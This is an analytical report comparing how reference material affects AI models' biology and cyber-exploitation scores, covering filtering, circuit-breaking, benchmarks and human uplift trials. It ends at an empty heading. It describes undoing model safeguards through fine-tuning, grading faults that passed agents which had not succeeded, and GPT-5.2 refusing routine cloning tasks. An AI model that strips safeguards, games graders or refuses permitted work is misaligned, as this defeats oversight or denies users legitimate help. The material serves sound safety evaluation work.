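Three studies show how a model's biology scores change with the material it can read. *Deep Ignorance* gave models a passage containing the answer, LABBench2 varied how much searching they had to do to find it, and OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss with a web browser. The studies made such different comparisons that their results are easy to misread side by side.

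### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether leaving hazard-related biology out of the training data makes an open-weight model safer. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design and training settings and differed only in which documents the researchers removed, so any difference in their scores should come from the data.

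The filter uses a list of about 6,000 terms that rarely appear outside the relevant biology. The strictest version drops every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage of training, a gentler version uses a small classifier to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. To test what the models had learned, the researchers had them rate each answer to 1,076 WMDP biology questions without seeing the other options. The unfiltered model scored 36.3%, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had little effect on their general knowledge.

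For the open-book test, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Each model answered the questions with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when both had it. The paper shows the scores as bars without printing their values, so the gap can only be estimated. In a blog post on the study, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the filtered models stayed slightly behind because the best answers draw on both the text and prior knowledge.

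On these questions, anyone with the abstract could make up for most of what the filter had removed. A developer who tested a filtered model only closed-book would get a very misleading picture of it.

The result also shows that a large open-book gap is not a sign of skill with documents. The unfiltered model did better in both conditions, but the filtered models had the larger gap because they scored lower closed-book and nearly matched it open-book.

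The filter was well suited to the topics in this test's questions. The researchers had compiled its list of terms and trained its classifier using 24,453 papers released with WMDP, the same collection that supplied the abstracts. On hazard-related questions from another source, the filtered models might score higher without documents, which would narrow the gap.

### What the 1,000 questions measured

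The paper describes the difficulty of the questions in two ways. The main text describes an extraction task, in which an expert should know the answer without the abstract, and a non-expert should find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The prompt in the appendix describes something closer to an application task. Claude should write a challenging question for an open-book "PhD-level test", with an answer that is in the abstract but takes a deep understanding and solid background knowledge to reach.

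The scores suggest that Claude mostly wrote extraction questions. The filtered models lacked much of the specialist background, so if most questions had needed it, they would have fallen well behind the unfiltered model even with the abstract. The unfiltered model was also small and not especially knowledgeable, so it probably couldn't have done well on truly PhD-level problems. This isn't conclusive, because the filtered models still knew plenty of general biology, which may have been all the background some questions needed. Giving a few non-experts the abstracts and a sample of the questions would settle this.

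The multiple-choice format also made the task easier, since a model only had to match one of four options to the passage. The options probably revealed little about the answer, because the filtered models scored no better than chance without the abstract. A more capable model might still find clues in the wording.

The study is therefore good evidence that removing knowledge from training does not stop a model from reading supplied text. It doesn't show whether a filtered model could adapt a published method to different equipment or notice a mistake in a protocol. Missing background knowledge could matter much more in those tasks, and if it does, filtering protects better than the open-book result suggests. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so another team could test them on these tasks.

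### Circuit-breaking and low open-book scores

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit-breaking, which trains an existing model to stop processing chosen topics. The training preserves the model's internal activity on harmless text but pushes it in a direction unrelated to the original on text about an unwanted topic, which disrupts the model's handling of that topic. When they added circuit-breaking to filtered models, the open-book scores fell sharply, even though the answer was in the prompt.

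A low open-book score can therefore come from a safeguard rather than an inability to use the document. This matters for open-weight models because users can remove some safeguards. In the closed-book tests, further training on even unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit-breaking, but it did not undo the effects of filtering. None of the defences held when an attacker combined further training with supplied documents.

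These were small models without chat training. The unfiltered one scored 52.8% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, while xAI reports 90.0% for Grok 4.6. A current commercial model scores so close to the maximum that it would probably show a much smaller gap on questions like these.

### LABBench2

LABBench2 tests ordinary biology research, not hazards, but it varies the supplied materials more finely, with three versions of each figure and table question. Edison Scientific, which released the benchmark, uses these versions to separate retrieval failures from other failures. The table gives the best score for each version on the leaderboard that Laurent and colleagues published.

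| What the model received | Questions about figures | Questions about tables |
|---|---|---|
| An image of the figure or table | 66.3% (GPT-5.2) | 95.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| The whole paper | 64.4% (GPT-5.2) | 88.0% (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Neither, so it had to find the paper | 42.6% (GPT-5.2) | 70.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

GPT-5.2 had the best score in all three versions of the figure questions, so that column shows how one model's performance changed. Out of 101 questions, it got 67 right with the image, 65 with the paper and 43 with neither. The two-question drop when it had to locate the figure within the paper could easily be chance. When it also had to find the paper, it got 22 fewer right, a drop of 21.8 points. Even if the two sets of answers are treated as unrelated samples, the 95% interval extends only about 13 points either side of that drop, so it is unlikely to be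 chance.

The retrieval formula from the previous section roughly estimates how often the search succeeded. Suppose GPT-5.2 gets 64.4% of questions right when it has the figure and none right when it doesn't. Its overall score of 42.6% would then mean it had the figure for 66% of the questions. If it guessed correctly on 10% of the questions where it lacked the figure, the estimate would fall to 60%.

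A model can find a paper without being able to see the figure in it. On questions that require reading one particular research paper, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 85.1%. It scored 90.9% on patents and 93.3% on clinical trials, but the best score on questions about papers' supplementary files was 36.8%. Laurent and colleagues conclude that models have become better at finding papers but still have trouble extracting information from them. Some of GPT-5.2's drop in score probably comes from cases where it reached the right web page but could not see the figure. A person could fix that by downloading the paper and uploading it, which would bring the score back towards 64.4%. The retrieval score therefore understates how well the model would perform for an attacker willing to do this.

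The column for tables is easier to misread because a different model led each version. The top scores differ by 18 points, but GPT-5.2 Pro's score fell by only 10 when it had to find the paper. Edison Scientific's *TableQA2 (pdf)*, the leaderboard for the whole-paper version, shows that it scored 80.0% when it had the paper and its tools.

Tools and reasoning effort can also distort the comparison. Laurent and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 scored 56.4% on the figure images without tools. The 66.3% in the table evidently comes from a run with web search, code execution and high reasoning effort. Comparing the image score without tools with the retrieval score would show a loss of 14 points instead of 24.

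Tools and higher reasoning effort together raised every model's average score across the whole benchmark by 15 to 26 points. GPT-5.2 rose from fourth of five models, at 34.5%, to first, at 60.9%, so a developer who relied on the scores without tools would underestimate how well it performs in practice compared with its rivals. These gains don't measure the value of documents alone, since running code helps with calculations and the extra reasoning may help with everything.

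### DNA sequences

LABBench2 also has 400 tasks on DNA and other biological sequences, such as designing primers, the short pieces of DNA that laboratories use to copy a chosen stretch. Evaluators can supply the sequence in the prompt or as a file, or have the model retrieve it if the task allows. Models did very poorly when they had to retrieve the sequence.

Without tools, GPT-5.2 scored 9.5% on the retrieval version and 11.5% in a June 2026 re-run of the benchmark that Laurent and colleagues released. These are closed-book scores, because a model without tools cannot look anything up. They show that GPT-5.2 can rarely reproduce a sequence from memory well enough to work with it. One wrong letter in a sequence can make the answer wrong, whereas a vague memory of a paper may be enough to answer a question about its findings.

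Laurent and colleagues report that retrieval scores stayed very low even when models could search the web with the latest tools, and they attribute this to the models' difficulty with specialist databases. The best score on a separate set of questions about such databases was 45.3%, which supports their explanation. Here too, a user who can copy a sequence from a database into the prompt avoids the step at which the model fails.

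Refusals affected one small part of the benchmark. In the June re-run, GPT-5.2 declined about 40% of the 14 tasks on planning a cloning experiment, citing biosecurity, which helps explain its score of 28.6%. These tasks are routine laboratory work, so a model may refuse proxy tasks even when they are harmless.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the newest of the five models on the overall leaderboard, and more recent models' scores may well drop less when they have to search. The models tested were already better at reading a supplied image or paper than at finding one, so later progress is likely to mainly improve the retrieval scores.

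### gpt-oss with and without a browser

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss concern hazards more directly, but they don't isolate the effect of documents. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attack with an altered copy of the model, which had a browser and training in how to use it. The copy also had extra biology training and no longer refused harmful requests, and any of these changes could have raised its score.

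On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the altered copy beat the expert mark of roughly 20%. The difference between these scores is almost useless for estimating how much the browser contributed. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the altered copy's improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals, but they don't say how much came from each.

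An evaluator would measure the browser's effect by comparing the same refusal-free model with and without browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) notes that the gpt-oss versions with and without the extra training both had browsing on the long-form questions. Comparing those versions therefore shows the effect of the training but not of the browser.

Search was also unlikely to supply the answers directly, because sites were blocked for ProtocolQA and the procedures in TroubleshootingBench were unpublished. For OpenAI's questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, finding an answer may require tracking down a paper's authors. The browser could mostly help with general background on these tests, so they are a much harder test of whether documents help than *Deep Ignorance*, where the abstract contained the answer.

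Even with the browser, gpt-oss scored below the expert baselines on both protocol tests. On the laboratory-knowledge questions, it beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' consensus score. This is some evidence that web access alone does not supply hands-on knowledge, at least for an open model from August 2025.

SecureBio's tests come closer to a clean comparison because they include DeepSeek R1 both with and without browsing. The altered gpt-oss beat both versions on average and was about 3 to 5 points ahead of R1 with browsing. However, OpenAI says the software used to give R1 a browser introduced some uncertainty. If that software worked badly, it would have lowered R1's browsing score and exaggerated gpt-oss's lead.

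Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous text and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. If this had left large gaps in the model's knowledge, a browser could have filled many of them. But Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model with similar general scores whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Half of a large collection may still cover most of its subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject altogether in *Deep Ignorance*. Evaluators therefore need to know how much data on a subject remained after filtering before they predict how much documents will help.

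### Why the three gaps cannot be pooled

| | *Deep Ignorance* | LABBench2 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | No document | An image of the exact figure or table | The released model without a browser |
| Compared with | An abstract containing the answer | The whole paper, or nothing | An altered copy with a browser |
| What else changed | Nothing | Nothing, if the model, tools and effort are the same | Refusals, biology data and practice at browsing |
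| What the difference measures | The benefit of reading the answer | The cost of having to look for it | The combined effect of search and further training |
| Models | Small research models | Commercial models from 2025 and early 2026 | One large open-weight model |

Averaging the two differences would be meaningless because *Deep Ignorance* starts with no reference material and adds it, while LABBench2 starts with the material in its most convenient form and takes help away. The scoring also differs. A model that guesses among four options starts at 25% and can gain at most 75 points, while a model that must write its own answer can start near zero.

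Combining LABBench2 and *Deep Ignorance* in the retrieval formula would produce a result that does not describe any model on any task. LABBench2 would supply the chance that a model finds a document, based on a commercial model looking for figures in research papers. *Deep Ignorance* would supply the chance that a model answers correctly once it has the document, based on a small model choosing among four options when given a short abstract. A model that reads abstracts well may still misread a figure, and it may find a paper easily but have trouble using it.

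A study that combined the three would test one current model, with its refusals removed, under matched conditions on hazard-related proxy tasks. LABBench2 is the best template because it already supplies the same material in several forms. It would need a true closed-book run for each question, and tasks that require the model to apply the document as well as read it.

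## Results in cybersecurity as agents are given more information

Evaluators can test the effect of reference material more cleanly with software flaws than with most of biology. For a single flaw, they can give the agent only the program, then add a description of the flaw, then add the patch (the change that fixed it). A computer can usually check whether the attack worked, so the grading stays the same however much information the agent receives.

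In a zero-day setting, the agent is told nothing about the flaw in advance, while in a one-day setting it gets the information about the flaw that is already public. One-day attacks matter because many computers keep running the old version of the software for months after a fix comes out.

In an early study from 2024, Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 published vulnerabilities. According to *xOffense* (2025), the model exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the official descriptions and 1 (7%) without them. Later benchmarks include more vulnerabilities and mostly find smaller gaps between the two conditions, partly because they define success differently.

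### Four levels of information about one flaw

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. An agent succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one, which the grading software checks by running the input on both. The success rates below are for GPT-4.1.

| Level | What the agent gets | Success rate |
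|---|---|---|
| 0 | The source code before the fix | 3.5% |
| 1 | The same, plus a short description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | The same, plus a record of where the program crashed | Well above Level 1 |
| 3 | The same, plus the patch and the fixed source code | Well above Level 1 |

The description nearly tripled the success rate, but this probably overstates how much it helped the agent's search. At Level 0, an agent that finds a flaw other than the target gets no credit, even if the flaw is real and serious, so the description also helps by identifying which flaw counts. When Wang and colleagues let agents look for any flaw in the latest versions of 431 projects, they confirmed 7 previously unknown flaws found with GPT-4.1 and 22 found with GPT-5, all of which the benchmark would have scored as failures.

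Memory does not seem to explain the Level 0 result. GPT-4.1 reproduced 5 of the 142 flaws published after its training data ended, which is also 3.5%. At Level 1, it reproduced 5.6% of these newer flaws and 9.7% of older ones. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but 142 flaws are too few to rule out some benefit from memory.

GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best Level 1 score in the study, 22.0% on a sample of 300 flaws. With minimal reasoning effort it scored 7.7%, so extra reasoning helped GPT-5 more than the description helped GPT-4.1.

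Current agents do far better, even with less convenient material. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 vulnerabilities from CyberGym but withholds the source code and the description. The agent gets only the compiled program, before and after the fix, as a user of commercial software would. Codex with GPT-5.6 triggered the vulnerability in 88% of tasks, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 in 85%, and Kimi Code with Kimi K3 in 64%. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and patch security bugs, the top three models in November 2026 scored between 77.9% and 80.4%.

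### How much a patch helps

Crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. CyberBinGym therefore has a separate exploitation score, for which the agent must retrieve a protected secret from a running copy of the program. Codex did so in 20% of tasks, Claude in 6% and Kimi in none. The researchers ran the main tests with the models' safeguards disabled and read the successful runs to reject any in which the agent had cheated.

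To measure the patch's contribution, Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex on 20 tasks with and without the fixed version of the program.

| | Without the fixed version | With the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the flaw | 11 of 20 (55%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Exploited the program | 2 of 20 (10%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

Comparing the fixed version with the old one shows the agent roughly where the flaw is. The agent can also use the fixed version to check its work before submitting, because a correct input crashes only the old version. A written report of the same flaw would not provide that check, so the 35-point gain does not come from information alone.

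The evidence that more information helps agents exploit flaws is weak. Even if Codex kept both of its earlier successes, three extra successes with no losses would give a p-value of 0.25. Results also vary a lot between runs. When Codex attempted 20 tasks three times each, it triggered the flaw in 68.3% of attempts, but triggered it at least once on 90% of tasks.

From reading the runs, the researchers concluded that in 17 of the 26 successful exploits by Codex and Claude, the agent found the flaw it used through differences between the two versions. In four others, Codex rated the patched flaw too weak to be useful and searched for a better one.

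Written descriptions added little once agents had both versions. On 50 tasks, Kimi triggered the flaw 64% of the time without a description and 70% with one, while Codex went from 90% to 86%. These are differences of three and two tasks, so neither is good evidence of a real effect.

### What the CVE-Bench figures mean

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications. In the zero-day setting, the agent gets the application's address and a list of eight kinds of damage, such as reading a protected database. It succeeds if it achieves any one of them. The one-day setting adds the flaw's published description from the US National Vulnerability Database.

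*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists two figures for each setting in the original results, 8% and 10% for zero-day and 7% and 12.5% for one-day. The first figure is the success rate for a single attempt. The second is the share of flaws that the agent exploited at least once in five attempts, as the column labels on Wizwand's *Cybersecurity vulnerability remediation on CVE-Bench (one-day)* confirm. Supplying the description therefore led to one more exploited flaw out of 40 when the agent had five attempts, but did not raise the success rate for a single attempt.

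The March 2025 paper also reports its one-day result inconsistently. Its introduction gives 13% as the best one-day result over five attempts, which matches 12.5% after rounding, but its results section gives 13% for zero-day and 25% for one-day. Anyone quoting CVE-Bench should state the version, the setting and the number of attempts.

The small gap is surprising after the 2024 study, especially since Fang worked on both that study and CVE-Bench. The scoring rule probably explains part of it. CVE-Bench gives credit for any successful attack on the application, so an agent with no description can exploit an easier flaw than the official one. Zhu and colleagues found that one agent, AutoGPT, did better without descriptions over five attempts for this reason. CyberGym's rule widens the gap because it penalises an agent for finding the wrong flaw. Two benchmarks could therefore report very different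 gaps for the same agent.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) later found faults in the grading. One check accepted a command that appeared in a log even if it had never run, and correcting this lowered success rates by up to 32.5 percentage points. Another check passed agents that contacted a forbidden server themselves, when the task was to make the application do so. Correcting that lowered rates by up to 10 points.

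Those reductions cannot apply to the whole benchmark. According to *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, the corrections affected nine and three tasks respectively, and nine is only 22.5% of the benchmark's 40 tasks. The researchers presumably measured the reductions on a subset. Even so, scores from before and after the audit are not comparable. For example, the 90% that Fan and colleagues list for GPT-5.3-Codex comes from version 1.0, which still had the faulty checks.

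Fan and colleagues also ran four open models on the corrected version 2.1, using a simple agent that made 16 attempts at each flaw. The table shows the percentage of flaws exploited.

| Model | Zero-day, one attempt | One-day, one attempt | Gap | Zero-day, 16 attempts | One-day, 16 attempts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.0 | 16.9 | 3.9 | 15.0 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.3 | 26.1 | 7.8 | 20.0 | 37.5 | 17.5 |
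| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.4 | 15.8 | 2.4 | 17.5 | 30.0 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.7 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 15.0 | 27.5 | 12.5 |

Additional attempts helped agents a great deal when they had a description of the vulnerability, but hardly at all otherwise. An agent looking in the wrong place tends to fail the same way each time, whereas one that knows roughly what to attack may succeed on a later try. Attackers can usually retry, so comparing single attempts may badly understate how much a published description helps them.

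Better software around the model narrowed the gap again. Fan and colleagues built an agent that diagnoses its failures and rewrites its own instructions and tools, with a budget of at most 16 runs per flaw. Kimi's gap fell from 17.5 points to 7.5, and Qwen's from 12.5 to zero, mainly because their zero-day scores rose. The gap therefore depends on the software and budget as well as the model, and a developer who tests with a basic agent may attribute to the documents gains that a better agent could have made without them.

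### Using hints to locate the difficulty

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses hints to find the stage of an attack at which the agent fails. One part has 110 flaws in 15 web applications. The other has eight simulated company networks with a total of 156 machines, where the agent starts at an entry point and tries to take over as many machines as it can.

| Level | Web applications | Company networks |
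|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The address of the entry point |
| 1 | Also which pages contain flaws | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of flaw on each page | Also specific known flaws and other weaknesses |

GPT-5.5 was the strongest model tested. Its average score over three runs rose from 16.1% at Level 0 to 33.0% at Level 2 on web applications, and from 31.7% to 46.3% on networks.

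On web applications, most of the improvement came from naming the vulnerable pages, which raised one agent's score by 21.8 points. Adding the type of flaw made a smaller and less consistent difference. This suggests that agents mainly struggled to find the pages. GPT-5.5 found 35% of flaws two steps into an application, but only 11% of those six steps in.

As in CyberGym, though, some of the gain may come from telling the agent which flaws count. The grader credits only flaws on the benchmark's list, so time spent on an unlisted flaw lowers the Level 0 score. Agents did find real flaws that were not on the list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program.

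Several agents did little better on the networks when given a map, while telling them about specific weaknesses helped more clearly. Agents often failed to use information they had already obtained. In one task, they broke into a company wiki but did not search it for the passwords that led to the next machine. More reference material would not necessarily fix this, because the agents already had access to the passwords.

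Retrying helped GPT-5.5 nearly as much as the hints did. Its Level 0 web score rises from 16.1% to 28.2% if a flaw counts as found when the model finds it in any of three runs. That is a gain of 12 points, compared with 17 points from both levels of hints together.

### General guidance and the 180 runs

Skill files and similar guides give general advice on how to attack a type of system, whereas the material discussed so far concerns a particular target. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam et al., 2026) reanalysed an experiment that compared four amounts of such advice. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden string. It tried each challenge three times with each amount of advice, for a total of 180 runs.

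| Written guidance | Length in tokens | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tools only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) | 20.1 minutes |
| Lessons from earlier attempts | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) | 19.1 minutes |
| Step-by-step templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) | 18.5 minutes |
| All of these, with guides to using them | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) | 17.1 minutes |

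The success rate was 8.9 points higher with the longest guidance than with the shortest (95% interval −6.8 to +24.6 points). A test for any difference among the four conditions gave p = 0.71, and one that took account of their order gave p = 0.25. The interval includes both a slight loss and the 16.2-point average gain that Chacko and colleagues cite from SkillsBench, so the result does not rule out a benefit, although the paper's title suggests that the guidance did not help.

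The experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. Only 90 of its 180 runs can be used to compare the shortest guidance with the longest. If the true gain had been 16.2 points, a standard test would have had roughly a 64% chance of detecting it. For a true gain of 8.9 points, the chance would have been about 20%, and raising it to 80% would take around 290 runs in each condition. These estimates assume that the runs are independent, but they are not, because the same 15 challenges were used throughout.

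The agent also had little room to improve. It failed only 10 of 45 runs with the shortest guidance, so the largest possible gain was 22.2 percentage points. Failures fell to 6, a 40% reduction that would be meaningful if it were real.

Chacko and colleagues propose that feedback from the environment replaced written advice. The agent's tools returned structured results within seconds, so it could see what had failed and correct itself. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot test it because every condition used the same tools. Comparing the results with other subjects in SkillsBench does not settle it either, because the tasks differ in many other ways. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge that the high starting score could explain the result equally well.

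Results from the other benchmarks only partly support the idea that feedback can replace written material. CyberGym also gives agents immediate feedback, since they can run an input, see what happens and try again, but a description still raised the success rate from 3.5% to 9.4%. If feedback replaces written material, it probably replaces general advice on method more than facts about the target, which agrees with one of the paper's predictions. In CyberBinGym, descriptions added little when agents could already check their work against the fixed program. This also fits the feedback explanation, although Codex was already at 90% without descriptions and had little room to improve.

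A proper test would vary the tools' feedback and the guidance separately, on harder challenges. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time without guidance, and guidance adds 16 percentage points when the tools return raw text but nothing when they return structured results. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 300 runs in each of the four conditions, or 1,200 in total, mostly on different challenges.

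### Which levels match a real attacker

| What the agent gets | Attacker with the same information | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| The program or its address alone | Someone looking for an unknown flaw | Realistic |
| A published description | Anyone who follows security announcements | Realistic |
| The program before and after a fix | Anyone who downloads both versions | Realistic, especially for commercial software |
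| A record of where the program crashed | Someone with a detailed bug report | Mostly diagnostic |
| A list of vulnerable pages with no further details | Almost nobody | Diagnostic |
| A map of a company's internal network | An employee, or someone who has stolen documents | Realistic for those attackers only |
| A list of weaknesses across a company's machines | Someone with a leaked security audit | Mostly diagnostic |

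Some levels that look realistic give agents more information than a real attacker would have. CyberGym's descriptions come from developers' notes on each fix, and the researchers removed flaws whose notes did not say enough about the location and cause. CVE-Bench uses the published description unchanged, which is closer to what an attacker would read. In AgentCyberRange, only 56 of the 110 web flaws are publicly known. Another 18 were undisclosed and the researchers created the other 36, so an attacker could not look up the type of these flaws, although Level 2 is based on the assumption that they could.

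An evaluation can give agents realistic information but still use unrealistic targets. CyberBinGym's main tests left out standard protections that many real programs have. With these protections turned on, Codex exploited only two of the 20 programs it had exploited without them.

CyberGym also has no level that supplies the public description and the patch without the crash record, because each level includes everything from the level below. Many real attackers are in that position, so an evaluator using CyberGym to study one-day attacks should add such a level.

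## Comparing the model with people who hold the same documents

If beginners score 20% on the varnish questions with the leaflet, a model that scores 75% with the same leaflet has an ability they lack, but if they score 80%, the model may add little. To interpret an open-book score, an evaluator therefore has to test people who have the same documents, enough time and similar tools.

Comparing the scores of people who have the documents but no AI with those of the model working alone gives a human baseline. Comparing the same people's scores with those of a similar group who also have the model gives the uplift (PMD − PD in the radio example). The baseline is cheaper because it needs only one group, but it doesn't measure how much the model would help people. A model might outscore everyone in the group and still be of little use to them if they ask it the wrong questions.

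Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that many published human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support claims that models outperform people.

### Setting up the comparison

1. Recruit people who resemble the attacker in the test plan. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them.
2. Give them the same frozen reference set as the model. If the model gets clean text and people get a scan they can't search, part of the difference comes from the file format.
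3. Use the same questions, word for word, and the same marking scheme. Graders should not know who or what wrote each answer.
4. Allow the same tools, except AI. Many search engines now show AI summaries, so it is safest to block AI on the network as well as forbid it.
5. Give people as long as the attacker would plausibly have. A model may finish in minutes, while a person needs an hour just to read a long paper, so equal time on the clock would not be a fair match. Collecting provisional answers at intervals shows whether people were still improving when time ran out.
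6. Decide how to pay people. A flat hourly rate gives them little reason to cheat but also little reason to try hard. A bonus for correct answers encourages both, so it requires closer monitoring.

An uplift trial also has to assign people to groups at random. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version the same throughout and checking whether anyone in the control group secretly used AI.

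The number of people limits precision, however many questions each one answers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average score of 12 people has a 95% margin of error of about 9.5 points. With 50 people, the margin is about 4.3 points.

### OpenAI's 2024 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an early large trial of this kind. The company recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Each person completed five written research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Expert graders scored the answers without knowing which had involved the model.

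Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and with about 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain doesn't show that experts benefit more.

Participants could search the web but GPT-4 could not, so it could not find documents for them, which is one of the main things a current model can do. Participants' search histories suggested that papers with step-by-step protocols were easier to find than OpenAI had expected. The scores are now only of historical interest, but later trials kept the internet-only comparison group.

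### The 2026 novice study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by researchers from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities. In the study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest task. Everyone had the internet, and the treatment group could also use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

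Overall, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold, or 12 percentage points. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, not of the accuracies.

The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for four of the tasks.

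| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with internet and models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (troubleshooting) | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (practical questions) | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | No baseline |
| Long-Form Virology (a design problem in several parts) | 0.582 | 0.534 | No baseline |

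This is good evidence that models help novices answer hard written questions, but it comes from few people. Six of the eight benchmarks rely on the same ten participants, who are too few to represent novices in general. They alternated between working with and without models, which helps control for differences in ability. But some had experience in testing models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of the models than a typical beginner would.

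The finding that novices with models beat experts on three of four benchmarks is weaker, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while novices had up to 90 minutes on the same kinds of question. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what any AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. This study compared novices who had models with experts who had no model and less time. A matched baseline would also give experts up to 90 minutes.

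Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology methods, the models alone scored 0.492, compared with 0.253 for novices with models and 0.325 for experts. A developer who used the models' score to estimate how well novices would do with them would have predicted nearly twice the novices' actual score.

### Why the models did not help with Long-Form Virology

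Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which novices with models did not score higher than novices without them. It was also the only one for which Zhang and colleagues describe giving participants the key published paper, which they had two hours to study before starting on six parts of a design problem. The researchers suggest that the models could help less because participants had to interpret the paper rather than search the literature. Scale AI also writes that supplying the paper probably reduced the benefit of having a model.

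This is plausible, because when the researchers ran models alone on the task without the paper, the models consistently found suitable literature. They could presumably have done the same for a person who did not have the paper. The internet-only group also scored 0.582, far above its scores on most other tasks, as one would expect if the paper supplied much of what the task required. But the tasks differ in difficulty and scoring, so the high score could have other causes.

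The main problem is that every participant in this task received the paper, so the study can't separate the paper's effect from everything else that was unusual about the task. For example, the models may have been poor at this kind of design problem or may have refused to help with it. Two of the four models the researchers tested alone refused most or all of the prompts. Participants could switch models, but refusals may still have reduced the help they received.

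The samples were also small, with fifteen people attempting the task and about seven or eight in each group. If we assume individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval for the models' effect would run from about −0.27 to +0.17, which is compatible with a sizeable benefit or a sizeable loss. Participants without models did better on three of the six parts and those with models did better on one, but with so few people, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

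Two other flaws mainly affect the comparison between people and models working alone. The models had to find literature that the people already had. The instructions for people accidentally left out a section worth three of the ten marking criteria for the last part. Zhang and colleagues marked people on the other seven criteria but did not re-mark the models on those seven. Neither flaw favours one group of people over the other, since both groups had the same paper and the same incomplete instructions.

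### An experiment that would settle the question

To test the explanation, researchers would randomly assign access to the paper as well as to the models, which requires four groups. All four would have internet access and work on a harmless problem of similar difficulty. The models' refusals should be turned off so that they cannot explain the result. The table gives invented scores for two possible explanations.

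| Explanation | Internet only | Internet and models | Internet and paper | Internet, paper and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper replaces the models' help | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| The models can't help with this problem | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The two explanations predict different scores only for people without the paper, and every group in the 2026 study had it. If scores again have a standard deviation of 0.2, an 80% chance of detecting the interaction in the first row would require about 32 people per group, or 128 in total. Paying them for 13 hours each at $50 an hour, the study's rate for coding participants, would cost about $83,000. Detecting an interaction half as large would require four times as many people.

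Even a clear interaction would not show what kind of help from the models the paper had replaced. The models might find the right paper for people, or they might explain the method well enough that people do not need the paper. Researchers could distinguish these by logging when each person in the groups not given the paper first opens it. They could also give a fifth group only the paper's title, so that its members would have little searching to do but would still need to read the paper.

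The researchers should also score progress over time, because a model that saves people a day of searching may not change their final result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this for a software task in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned people to an older or newer Claude model and gave everyone eight hours to speed up the same piece of software. People with the newer model reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours.

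### The Active Site laboratory trial

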